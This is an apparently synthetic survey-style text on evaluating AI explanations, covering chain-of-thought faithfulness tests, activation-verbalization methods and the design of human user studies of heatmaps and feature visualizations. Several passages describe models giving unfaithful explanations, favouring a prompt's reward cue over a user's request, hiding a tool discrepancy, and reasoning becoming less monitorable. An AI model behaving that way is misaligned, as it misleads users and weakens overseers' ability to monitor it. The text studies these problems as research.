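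Tests that use simple hints may understate how often a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, because a model can follow "the answer is B" without working anything out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) hides the hint in a puzzle, such as a multiplication, that the model has to solve first. It tests eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and measures how much each needs written reasoning to decode the hint. For multiplication, this measure was at most 0.12 for Opus 4.8 and between 0.44 and 0.56 for GPT-5.5. The models tended to write out the decoding even when they did not need to. This is encouraging, but nobody had told them to hide anything. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is less monitorable than that of its earlier models.

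Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that cue tests have a different problem. The tests only work on models whose answers change in response to cues, and this happens less often with newer models. If a cue changes five answers out of 500, the acknowledgement rate is based on only five cases.

### Changing the factor that the explanation cites

Testers use a cue test to find something missing from an explanation, and a counterfactual test to check what the explanation contains. In a counterfactual test, the tester changes one factor that the explanation cites, keeps the rest of the input the same, and asks the model again. If the explanation was right that this factor decided the answer, the answer should change.

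Suppose someone explains the flu model's score of 1 by saying "because the patient has a fever". If the patient has only a fever, removing it lowers the score to 0, so the explanation passes. But if the patient also has a cough, the score stays at 1 and the explanation fails, even though the fever alone would have been enough for that score. A tester should therefore also remove the cough and keep the fever, to check whether the fever is sufficient.

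The test can expose principles that a model states but doesn't follow. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for this dilemma.

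Researchers can also change the input before they look at the explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts material into questions and records which insertions change the model's decision. It does this separately for each model because an insertion that affects one may not affect another. It then trains models to mention the insertions that influenced them. Half of the test cases contain insertions that made no difference, so a model can't succeed by mentioning every insertion.

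*CRoS* (2026) describes another training method and gives examples in which the resulting model mentions a hint that a differently trained model uses without mentioning. In these examples, both models still switch from the right answer to the wrong one suggested by the hint, but a reader who sees the hint mentioned may notice the mistake.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, a tester can check whether the answer depends on that reasoning. The tester alters the reasoning and has the model answer the same question from the altered version. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rephrasing it.

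For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 might write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408". A tester can change 68 to 78, delete the total and let the model continue. If it answers 418, it used the altered step. If it answers 408, it either didn't use the step or corrected the mistake. The tester can also delete all the reasoning and ask for an immediate answer. If the model still gives 408, it didn't need the written steps.

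*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter version in which the model has to answer from the explanation alone and may reply "unknown". A model then edits the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer, and the test checks whether the answer changes to match. This shows whether the explanation contains enough to determine an answer, but not whether the model relied on those reasons when it had the whole question.

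Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of the written reasoning varied greatly between tasks. They also found that a model with 13 billion parameters depended more on its reasoning than smaller or larger models did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* questions whether this dependence measures faithfulness, arguing that it partly reflects the model's accuracy. A model that can multiply 17 by 24 in one step will look unfaithful on this measure, although its written working may match what it calculated.

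The essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that Turpin and colleagues' experiment rejected a very simple account, in which the question affects only the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. This shows that something other than the reasoning can influence the answer, but not that the reasoning has no influence or is false.

Some systems produce the answer directly from the explanation. In a design that Young attributes to Lyu and colleagues, a language model translates the question into a program, and running the program gives the answer. The program is therefore a faithful account of how the answer follows from the translation. It doesn't explain why the language model translated the question that way, and many questions can't be turned into a program.

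### Predicting the model from its explanation

The tests so far mostly look for faults. Mayne and colleagues instead measured how much useful information self-explanations contain, by checking whether they help another model predict what the first one will do. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
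3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first answer and predicts the model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

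If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A negative gain means that the explanations made predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Explanations improved predictions for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. The result held when the researchers changed the predictors and prompts, and when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. Gains were smallest on moral dilemmas, at 6%, and largest on a diabetes dataset, at 43%.

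Any sensible explanation of an answer might help with prediction, whoever wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points for the other families. The models' own explanations therefore contain something extra, but most of the gain doesn't depend on a model having special knowledge of itself.

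The explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 6% to 15% of predictions, depending on the model. Random variation in the models' answers only partly explains why the gain was not higher. With Qwen3-32B, explanations produced a gain of 36%, while a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have achieved 78%. Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that models were hiding social bias and mostly found none. When models predicted people's incomes, for instance, their explanations misled more often about the effects of education and occupation than about those of race or sex.

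For the patient with both symptoms in the flu model, the explanation "either symptom is enough" would let a predictor get every other patient right, while "flu needs both symptoms" would make it wrong about the two patients with one symptom. This test would therefore score the better explanation higher, which is what most users need, but it can't show that both explanations leave out the hidden neuron.

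Written reasoning can also be useful when it is incomplete. METR, an organization that evaluates what AI models can do and what risks they pose, reports experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggesting that this reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor their models. A developer who wants to catch a model cheating on a test needs the reasoning to reveal the cheating, but doesn't need it to record every step behind the answer.

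### Putting activations into words

Another approach bases the explanation on the model's activations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers train an explaining model to answer questions about a target model's internals, such as which inputs activate a particular combination of neurons. If the combination responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right answer is "city names". The researchers can find the right answers by running the target model on many inputs, but only for questions they know how to test.

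Several such studies found that models explain their own internal workings better than other models do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this isn't evidence of introspection, because a model already works with its own activation patterns, while a different model has to learn how those patterns correspond to its own.

Natural language autoencoders don't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model. One turns the activations h from a layer into a short text, and the other turns the text back into activations ĥ. Training rewards texts that allow a close reconstruction, measured by

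share of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Theirs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't show that the words are true. Before the main training, both copies learn from Claude's guesses about what a model might represent at each point in a text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeats the training on a small model with deliberately false guesses from Claude. The reconstruction score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for ordinary guesses, yet a judge model rated 99.3% of the claims in the resulting texts as implausible. The score probably stayed high partly because the last paragraph of each text usually quotes the final word of the input correctly, which alone is enough for a fairly good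 reconstruction.

Even with ordinary guesses, only 7.6% of the small model's claims were plausible by the end of training. In the texts for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about general themes were judged plausible, but only 24% of claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for themes, especially ones that recur over several words, and treating single facts with suspicion.

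Stronger evidence comes from editing the explanation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the explanation of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with the new rhyme. In another experiment, the prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd numbers more common. This result is more convincing because the edit didn't contain the new answer.

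A description is also more credible when a different method supports it. When a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate analysis of which features influenced the output supported this. But a description that fits the activations may only repeat what was in the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines this problem, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the whole input would probably do well on their tests with known answers. Having another model write descriptions from the input alone is therefore a useful control.

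### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reads words from activations without training a second model to write them. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers J for each layer. For activations h, the lens then calculates

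word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm rescales the numbers and W is the model's own table for turning final-layer values into word scores. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations tend to make the model say, now or later.

The lens can reveal steps that never appear in the output. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

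Gurnee and colleagues tested these readings by changing the model's activations. They asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer" just before the model named it. When they replaced the soccer component with the rugby component, the model answered "rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

The researchers then split the activations for a concept into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part held only about 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. This is good evidence that the lens finds what the model can report. It also means that most of what the model represents about a concept has little direct effect on what it reports. But the lens gives only single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first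 third of the layers.

One experiment suggests why a self-explanation might leave out a real influence. The model read a passage set in the past. When it had to predict the next word, its predictions fitted the tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When it was asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. The tense had shaped the model's predictions even when the word "past" wasn't among those the model was ready to say.

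## Designing a test of whether people understand

Checking a self-explanation, a heatmap or a rule against the model doesn't show whether anyone learns from it. That takes an experiment with people, and few researchers run one. Suh and colleagues found such studies in only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI. They looked closely at 237 relevant papers that used a phrase such as "user evaluation". Even among these, 109 included no test of the explanations on people. Some researchers claimed their method was explainable by design, and others only compared its output with labels people had written earlier.

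### Define what people should be able to do

The first step, before choosing a measure, is to write down what a person should be able to do after seeing the explanation. "Doctors will be able to say how the score changes when a symptom goes away" is specific enough to test, while "Doctors will understand the flu model" is too vague. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) lists five purposes an explanation can have: helping people improve a model, learn from it, know when to rely on it, get a different decision from it, or stay engaged with it. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

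*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) criticizes researchers for measuring understanding without connecting it to a practical use. It argues that every study should name a decision, the unknown fact that makes the decision right or wrong, and the value of each outcome. In the paper's example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one is worth a fixed amount between 0 and 1.

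The next step is to calculate the most that anyone could gain:

largest possible gain = R(case) − R(no case)

R(case) is the average score of an ideal reasoner who has all the information about each case. R(no case) is the same reasoner's average score when they know only how common each outcome is. Suppose a nurse has to predict which of 100 patients the flu model will label as sick, and the model labels 40. Someone who knows only this number should always answer "not sick", and will be right 60% of the time. Perfect reasoning from the symptoms gives 100%, so the largest possible gain is 40 percentage points. But if nurses already get 97% right without help, no explanation can add more than 3 points.

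Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the input and output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both, so it can only help people use information they would otherwise miss. They therefore recommend a pilot study without explanations to measure how much people miss. In one experiment on product reviews, such a pilot would have predicted the disappointing result that four kinds of explanation changed people's accuracy by at most 2 points.

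### Choose the measure

| Measure | What people do | What success shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's output on new cases | They have learned something that goes with the output | That they know the reason for the output |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Say what the output will be after a change to the input | They know how the model responds to such changes | That they could predict it on very different cases |
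| Spotting a flawed model | Say whether a model has a fault | They can find this kind of fault | That they would find a fault nobody had planted |
| Decisions with the model's help | Decide something after seeing the output | The explanation improves their decisions | That they understand the model |
| Self-report | Rate their own understanding | They feel that they understand | That they do |

Forward simulation is a common choice, and Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend it as a minimum requirement in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They argue that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it doesn't help people predict the model's output in a controlled setting. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, which highlights punctuation when the model is wrong, is a possible exception because it would improve decisions without teaching anyone how the model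 works. Forward simulation suits people who need to anticipate a model's behavior, such as safety testers. For a doctor who will see the model's output before choosing a treatment, measuring the doctor's decisions is a better test.

To test whether people can spot a flawed model, the researcher has to know what the flaw is, so they usually plant it. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts said whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it. Misleading explanations led people to trust a model that people found untrustworthy when they saw how it worked. Trust seemed to depend mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. A test like this also needs a sound model for comparison. If 60% of people report a fault in the flawed model and 50% report one in the sound model, most reports about the flawed model probably come from general suspicion rather than from noticing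 the flaw.

Self-reports are easy to collect and can show whether people would want to use an explanation, but they are a poor substitute for the other measures. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict a language model's answers to altered questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

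### Ask about the flu patient

A patient has a fever and a cough, and the flu model gives a score of 1. What will the score be if the fever goes away?

The answer is 1, because a cough alone is enough for that score. Someone who has read the rule "the score is 1 if the patient has a fever or a cough" can work this out. Someone who has seen a heatmap with 0.5 for each symptom may subtract the fever's share and say 0.5. The heatmap divides the score correctly, but it doesn't show what the score would be with only a cough.

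A right answer to this one question is weak evidence of understanding, because someone who was given no explanation might also assume that nothing will change. It helps to also ask what the score will be if both symptoms are removed.

| What the person has seen, and a likely way to read it | Fever goes | Both go |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap from integrated gradients (0.5 and 0.5), subtracting the scores | 0.5 | 0 |
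| Heatmap from removing one symptom at a time (0 and 0), subtracting the scores | 1 | 1 |
| The rule "fever or cough" | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing, assuming no change | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 |

Only the person who read the rule gets both right. People should be able to write any number, because a form that offers only 0 and 1 would hide the first reader's mistake.

The choice of changes also affects the results. Hong and Roth altered questions in seven ways, and people's accuracy without an explanation ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the alteration. When the new question was nearly the same as the old one, many people did well by repeating the model's first answer. Results are therefore worth reporting separately for cases where the output changes and cases where it stays the same.

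### Set up the comparison groups

Researchers should randomly assign people to see the explanation or not, and give both groups the same cases and practice. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) notes that many study designs include a condition without explanations. Hong and Roth tested everyone first without explanations and then with them. Separate groups are safer because people may improve through practice between the two tests.

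A third group should see a meaningless explanation that looks like the real one, because people may pay more attention, or agree more readily, just because they have received an explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study in which meaningless explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, real heatmaps raised people's accuracy by 10 points compared with no explanation, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. So the content of the real heatmaps may account for only about 3 of the 10 points, and both figures are uncertain enough that even this difference could be chance.

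A placebo can be the explanation of a different case, as in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026). Accuracy was 45.0% with no written explanation, 45.8% with the placebo and 47.9% with the real one, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This method doesn't work for a rule that describes the whole model, because the same rule applies to every case. A true but uninformative statement, such as the number of patients in the training data, would be a better placebo there.

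### Choose the cases and hide the answers

People who know a subject can often predict an accurate model's output without understanding the model. If a model labels 95% of animal photographs correctly, someone who has never seen an explanation can predict most of its labels by naming the animals. Researchers can prevent this by using a task that people cannot solve by eye, or by including many cases that the model gets wrong. They should also tell participants to predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

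Wrong outputs matter just as much when a test measures whether people make better decisions. Suppose people choose between two options, and an explanation raises the share of the model's right outputs they accept from 80% to 90%, and the share of its wrong outputs they accept from 30% to 50%. If the model is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy rises from 79% to 86%. If the model is right 60% of the time, their accuracy falls from 76% to 74%. The explanation increases overreliance by the same amount in both cases, but with the better model, overall accuracy rises anyway. Reporting acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs separately would show the overreliance in both cases.

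In a forward simulation test, participants should not be able to see the model's output, either directly or in the explanation. If a self-explanation ends "so the patient has flu", they can copy the answer instead of predicting it. Researchers can either remove such clues or show explanations only during training.

### Set the sample size and publish the plan

Decide on the smallest difference that would matter in practice, then calculate how many people the study needs to detect it. For two groups of equal size, a common approximation is

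people per group = 2 × (2.49 × SD / difference)²

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. The factor 2.49 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size with a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. If the SD is 17.3 points, detecting a difference of 8.6 points takes 50 people per group, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 148 per group.

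*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, advises calculating how many participants each study needs, because the number depends on the design. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) points out that with a very large sample, a difference too small to matter can still be statistically significant. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers with human studies did not report how many people took part, and that some studies had only two or three experts. Many others recruited students to evaluate tools for doctors, pilots or security specialists.

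Preregistration means publishing the main measure, the comparisons, the sample size and the rules for excluding participants before collecting data. Without it, researchers can try many comparisons and report the best one. If an explanation has no effect, 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result.

### A full example with heatmaps of known correctness

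Baer and colleagues wanted to know whether more faithful heatmaps help people understand a model better. With a real model, nobody knows exactly how faithful a heatmap is, so they invented both the data and the AI. Each case was a wavy line made of 200 points. A stretch of 30 points somewhere in the line contained an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. The rest of the line rose and fell by similar amounts, so people could not easily find the right stretch by eye.

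A heatmap over the line showed which part the AI had supposedly used. In the 100% group, the heatmap covered the right stretch. In the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it did. Even a perfect heatmap didn't reveal the answer, because it didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, were recruited online in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's class for 20 training cases, learning the answer after each one, and then for 20 test cases without learning the answers. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 50%.

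| Heatmap correctness | People | Average accuracy | Difference from the 100% group, with 95% interval | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | – | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | −6.6 points (−14.8 to 1.7) | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | −14.6 points (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | −16.5 points (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The result for 85% is inconclusive, because the interval includes both no difference and a large one. Baer and colleagues had planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but it was 23.7 in the 100% group and 17.9 in the 85% group. With the combined standard deviation of about 21 points, detecting a difference of 6.6 points would take about 125 people per group.

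They had also planned to test whether they could rule out a large drop in accuracy, a step many studies leave out. They set the size at 10 points, or two more mistakes in 20 cases. They could rule out a drop that large between the 70% and 55% groups, and they suggest that below some threshold above 70%, further errors in the heatmap make little difference. But people in the 70% group were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. An easier task might have shown a further decline.

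The 100% group was split in a way the averages don't show. Twenty-three of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right, which someone guessing would do less than 1% of the time. Many of the others stayed near 50%, so a perfect heatmap was almost no help to them. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right.

Baer and colleagues also asked people to describe the pattern that the AI used. Of the 23 who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, 12 described the right pattern, 9 described a wrong one, such as a general trend, and 2 gave no pattern. Some may have learned the pattern but been unable to put it into words, and others may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the AI. Asking for a description as well as predictions takes little extra effort, and it shows that a good forward simulation score can have more than one cause.

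People's ratings of their own understanding did not reliably predict their accuracy. In the 55% group, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole did little better than guessing. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy in the 100% group and, in most cases, hardly at all in the others.

The study had no group without a heatmap and none with a random one. We therefore can't tell whether the 70% heatmaps contained too little information or drew people's attention to the wrong place. The invented AI was also never wrong, so the study can't show whether people would notice an AI that had learned a bad rule.

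### Language models in place of people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers give the test to a language model instead. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to compare ways of explaining text classifiers through labelled combinations of neurons. The language model reads a description of the task, usually with an explanation of the classifier. In most versions, it then sees examples of the classifier's outputs. Finally, it predicts the outputs for new texts without any explanation of those texts. Running 24,560 versions of the experiment with GPT-4o-mini cost about $7.

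The language model can also solve the task without explanations, just as people can name the animal in a photograph. Explanations made no detectable difference when GPT-4o-mini saw the real class names, but they helped after Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". The explanation methods ranked similarly across three language models, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof the ranking would be the same for people.

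Kenny and colleagues made that comparison by giving 14 language models adapted versions of five human studies. The average correlation between the models' rankings and people's was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is encouraging, but three of the studies had only three conditions to rank. Two random rankings of three things are identical one time in six and positively correlated half the time. Agreement was also less reliable when the human groups differed only slightly. In the study about improving a model, two of the language models' rankings had a correlation of −0.5 with people's.

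A language model can rank two explanations correctly without matching people's scores, as long as the gap between its scores and theirs is similar for both. Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 60% with another. If the model scores 10 points higher than people with the first and 12 points higher with the second, it gets 74% and 72%, so the ranking is still correct. If the second gap were 17 points, the model would get 77% with the second explanation and wrongly rank it above the first.

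Hong and Roth found that a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. On a wider set of questions, explanations raised the accuracy of two language models by about 15 and 30 points on average, compared with 2 points for people. Mayne and colleagues used language models as predictors, so the gains they measured may be much larger than people would get from the same explanations. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) also reports that language models do not react as people do to small wording changes that alter a question's meaning.

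Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to supplement user studies. A researcher with ten versions of an explanation and money to test two could use several language models to choose which two to test on people. It would help to include a comparison whose result in people is already known, because if the language models get that one wrong, their other rankings deserve little weight.

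## What people learned from each kind of explanation

User studies often test only one kind of explanation, and the tasks differ from kind to kind. People who see a saliency map may have to predict the model's output, or just say whether the highlighted words make sense. People who see pictures of what excites a neuron usually have to predict when that neuron will activate, and they learn nothing about the output from this. If people score 90% in one study and 65% in another, the difference may reflect the tasks more than the explanations.

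### Predicting outputs from saliency maps

Saliency maps gave people little or no help in two early experiments. Leavitt and Morcos describe one from 2017 by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in which people tried to predict the behaviour of a model that answers questions about photographs. Maps of the important parts of the photograph, the important words in the question, or both did not improve people's predictions. In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues asked people to anticipate a network's output for new images and found that saliency maps helped only a little.

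Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the maps may look meaningful to people but have nothing to do with the model. If so, more faithful maps would help. But even a perfectly faithful map might not be enough, because it doesn't show what the network detected in the marked area. Baer and colleagues' experiment with invented data supports both explanations. People predicted the AI's answers less well when the heatmaps were wrong, but many who saw perfect heatmaps still did little better than guessing.

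The models in the 2017 and 2020 experiments are old, and people might find current models easier or harder to predict. But a heatmap of a current model leaves out the same information.

### Accepting random highlights

Some researchers ask people whether an explanation looks right instead of asking them for predictions, which can show how critically people read it. Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, used the language model RoBERTa to label ten reviews of products and restaurants as positive or negative. They highlighted the five words with the highest gradient scores in five of the reviews, and five words chosen at random from the remaining words in the other five. Fifty-six people saw each review with its label and said whether the highlighted words strongly suggested that label.

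On average, people accepted 4.02 of the 5 real explanations but rejected only 2.41 of the 5 random ones, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people who have already seen the label invent a connection between it and the highlighted words. In a complaint about a refund, for instance, a reader might take even "team" and "process" as signs of frustration.

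The high acceptance rate doesn't justify Rahimi and Jain's further conclusion that the real highlights help people see which words mattered most to the model. Readers accept "worthless" as a sign of a negative review because they know English, and they would accept it just as readily if the word hadn't affected RoBERTa's output.

Even the gap between real and random highlights is hard to interpret, because they were on different reviews. One unusually easy review among the five with real highlights could have raised the average noticeably. Showing each review with real highlights to half the people and with random highlights to the other half would remove this problem. The researchers also treated all ten labels as correct, so the experiment can't show whether highlights persuade people to accept wrong labels. Its main finding does fit the experiment on fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues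 reanalysed, in which random highlights raised people's accuracy almost as much as real ones.

### Adding named concepts to a heatmap

Some newer methods try to show what the network found as well as where. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, split a heatmap into parts with names, such as "yellow beak" for a picture of a hornbill. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class. A segmentation program then outlines these attributes in photographs, and ConEx discards those that are too rare or cover too little of the object.
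2. For each attribute, ConEx averages the network's activations for outlined pieces that show it, and subtracts the average for pieces that show other attributes. The result is a pattern of activation that represents the attribute.
3. For a new photograph, ConEx makes a map of where this pattern occurs and multiplies it by a map from layer-wise relevance propagation. A place is bright only if the attribute is present there and the place contributed to the class score.
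4. It weights each attribute's map by the share of the class probability that disappears when a program blacks out the attribute. If the probability of "hornbill" falls from 0.8 to 0.6 without the beak, the beak's weight is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25.

Fifty-eight people took a test of how recognizable such concepts are. They saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five in the same class, each illustrated by typical examples. Everyone saw concepts from ConEx and from two older methods, ACE and MCD, all for the same image network, ResNet-50. They also said which concepts they could recognize at all.

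| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people found recognizable |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

ConEx's advantage in matching is unlikely to be due to chance. But people could choose up to three of the five candidates, and three random picks would include the right one 60% of the time, so the percentages can't be compared directly with the 20% expected from a single guess. People found MCD's concepts recognizable more often than ACE's but matched them correctly much less often, so whether people found concepts recognizable was a poor guide to whether they could tell them apart.

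ConEx has a built-in advantage on this test because it starts from attributes that a language model has already put into words. If a network relied partly on a texture that has no name, ConEx would miss it. To test faithfulness, Elisha and colleagues separately checked that hiding the marked regions changes the output. The user study shows that people can recognize the concepts, but participants weren't asked to use them to predict the network's output, and no group saw a plain heatmap.

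### Radiologists' opinions of a heatmap

Experts may judge saliency maps more strictly than volunteers who look at birds and dogs. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, trained a network to detect a group of inherited muscle diseases in magnetic resonance images. It combines a smaller network that captures the whole image with another that concentrates on local detail. Seven radiologists with experience of these diseases marked the affected areas themselves, commented on the network's saliency maps, and filled in a questionnaire about their satisfaction with the maps and their trust in the network.

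The network classified images accurately, but the study found that the maps still fell short in anatomical precision and clinical usefulness. This is direct evidence about what specialists want from an explanation, which a study of students could not have provided. It is weaker evidence about the maps' faithfulness, because a map can correctly show what the network relied on and still differ from a radiologist's outline.

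The study was also small. Only five of the muscle images had a reference outline by a senior radiologist, and the seven radiologists worked on the same images. They did not diagnose patients with and without the maps, so the study can't show whether the maps would improve or worsen their diagnoses.

### Which photograph will activate the neuron?

Studies of neuron signals have mostly used a different test. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared synthetic pictures, made by Olah and colleagues' version of activation maximization, with ordinary photographs. In each trial, a person saw pictures that activate one feature map in InceptionV1 strongly and pictures that activate it very little. The person chose which of two new photographs would activate the feature map more, and was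 told after each answer whether it was right.

Ten people took part in the main experiment. Their accuracy without reference pictures was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often certain of their correct answers. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and did not expect them to help more than the synthetic pictures.

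In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. When people saw only one strongly activating picture, their accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic pictures and 73% for photographs. This matters because publications often show a single synthetic picture for each neuron. In a further comparison, feature maps that researchers had chosen as especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

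Photographs had one advantage in this test because the images people had to judge were also photographs. The researchers deliberately tested people on photographs, since anyone who uses the network in practice needs to understand how it responds to real images.

The scores are probably close to the best that people can achieve, because the researchers made the task as easy as possible by choosing test photographs from among those with the highest and lowest activations. In the flu model, the hidden neuron's activation is 1 for a patient with no symptoms and 0 for a patient with both, so after a few examples anyone could tell which of these two activates it more. Choosing between a patient with a fever of 0.3 and no cough (activation 0.7) and one with a cough of 0.4 and no fever (activation 0.6) would be much harder. Even a person who answered every question correctly would still not know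 that the neuron lowers the flu score.

### Covering part of the photograph

Supporters of synthetic pictures could reply that the pictures help in a different way, by separating what activates a neuron, such as a dog's eyes, from what usually appears alongside it, such as the rest of the face. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people learn this from the pictures.

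In one experiment, researchers took photographs that strongly activate a feature map in InceptionV1 and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a square, using a program to place one square where it reduced the activation as much as possible and the other where it reduced it as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the feature map more. For example, if the feature map responded to eyes, someone who knew this would choose the copy in which the eyes were still visible.

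Five groups of 50 people, all recruited online, took the test. One group saw nine synthetic reference pictures, one saw nine photographs, and one saw a mixture. A fourth group saw photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, and the fifth saw no reference pictures.

The group without references was right 60% of the time, and every other group scored 66% or 67%. So the synthetic pictures helped a little but had no clear advantage over photographs. Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, also took the test and did about equally well with every kind of picture.

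People scored 60% with no information about the feature map. They may have assumed that covering the main object matters more than covering a patch of sky, which is often true. A study without this group would have had to compare its results with the 50% expected from guessing, which would have made the pictures look more than twice as helpful as they were.

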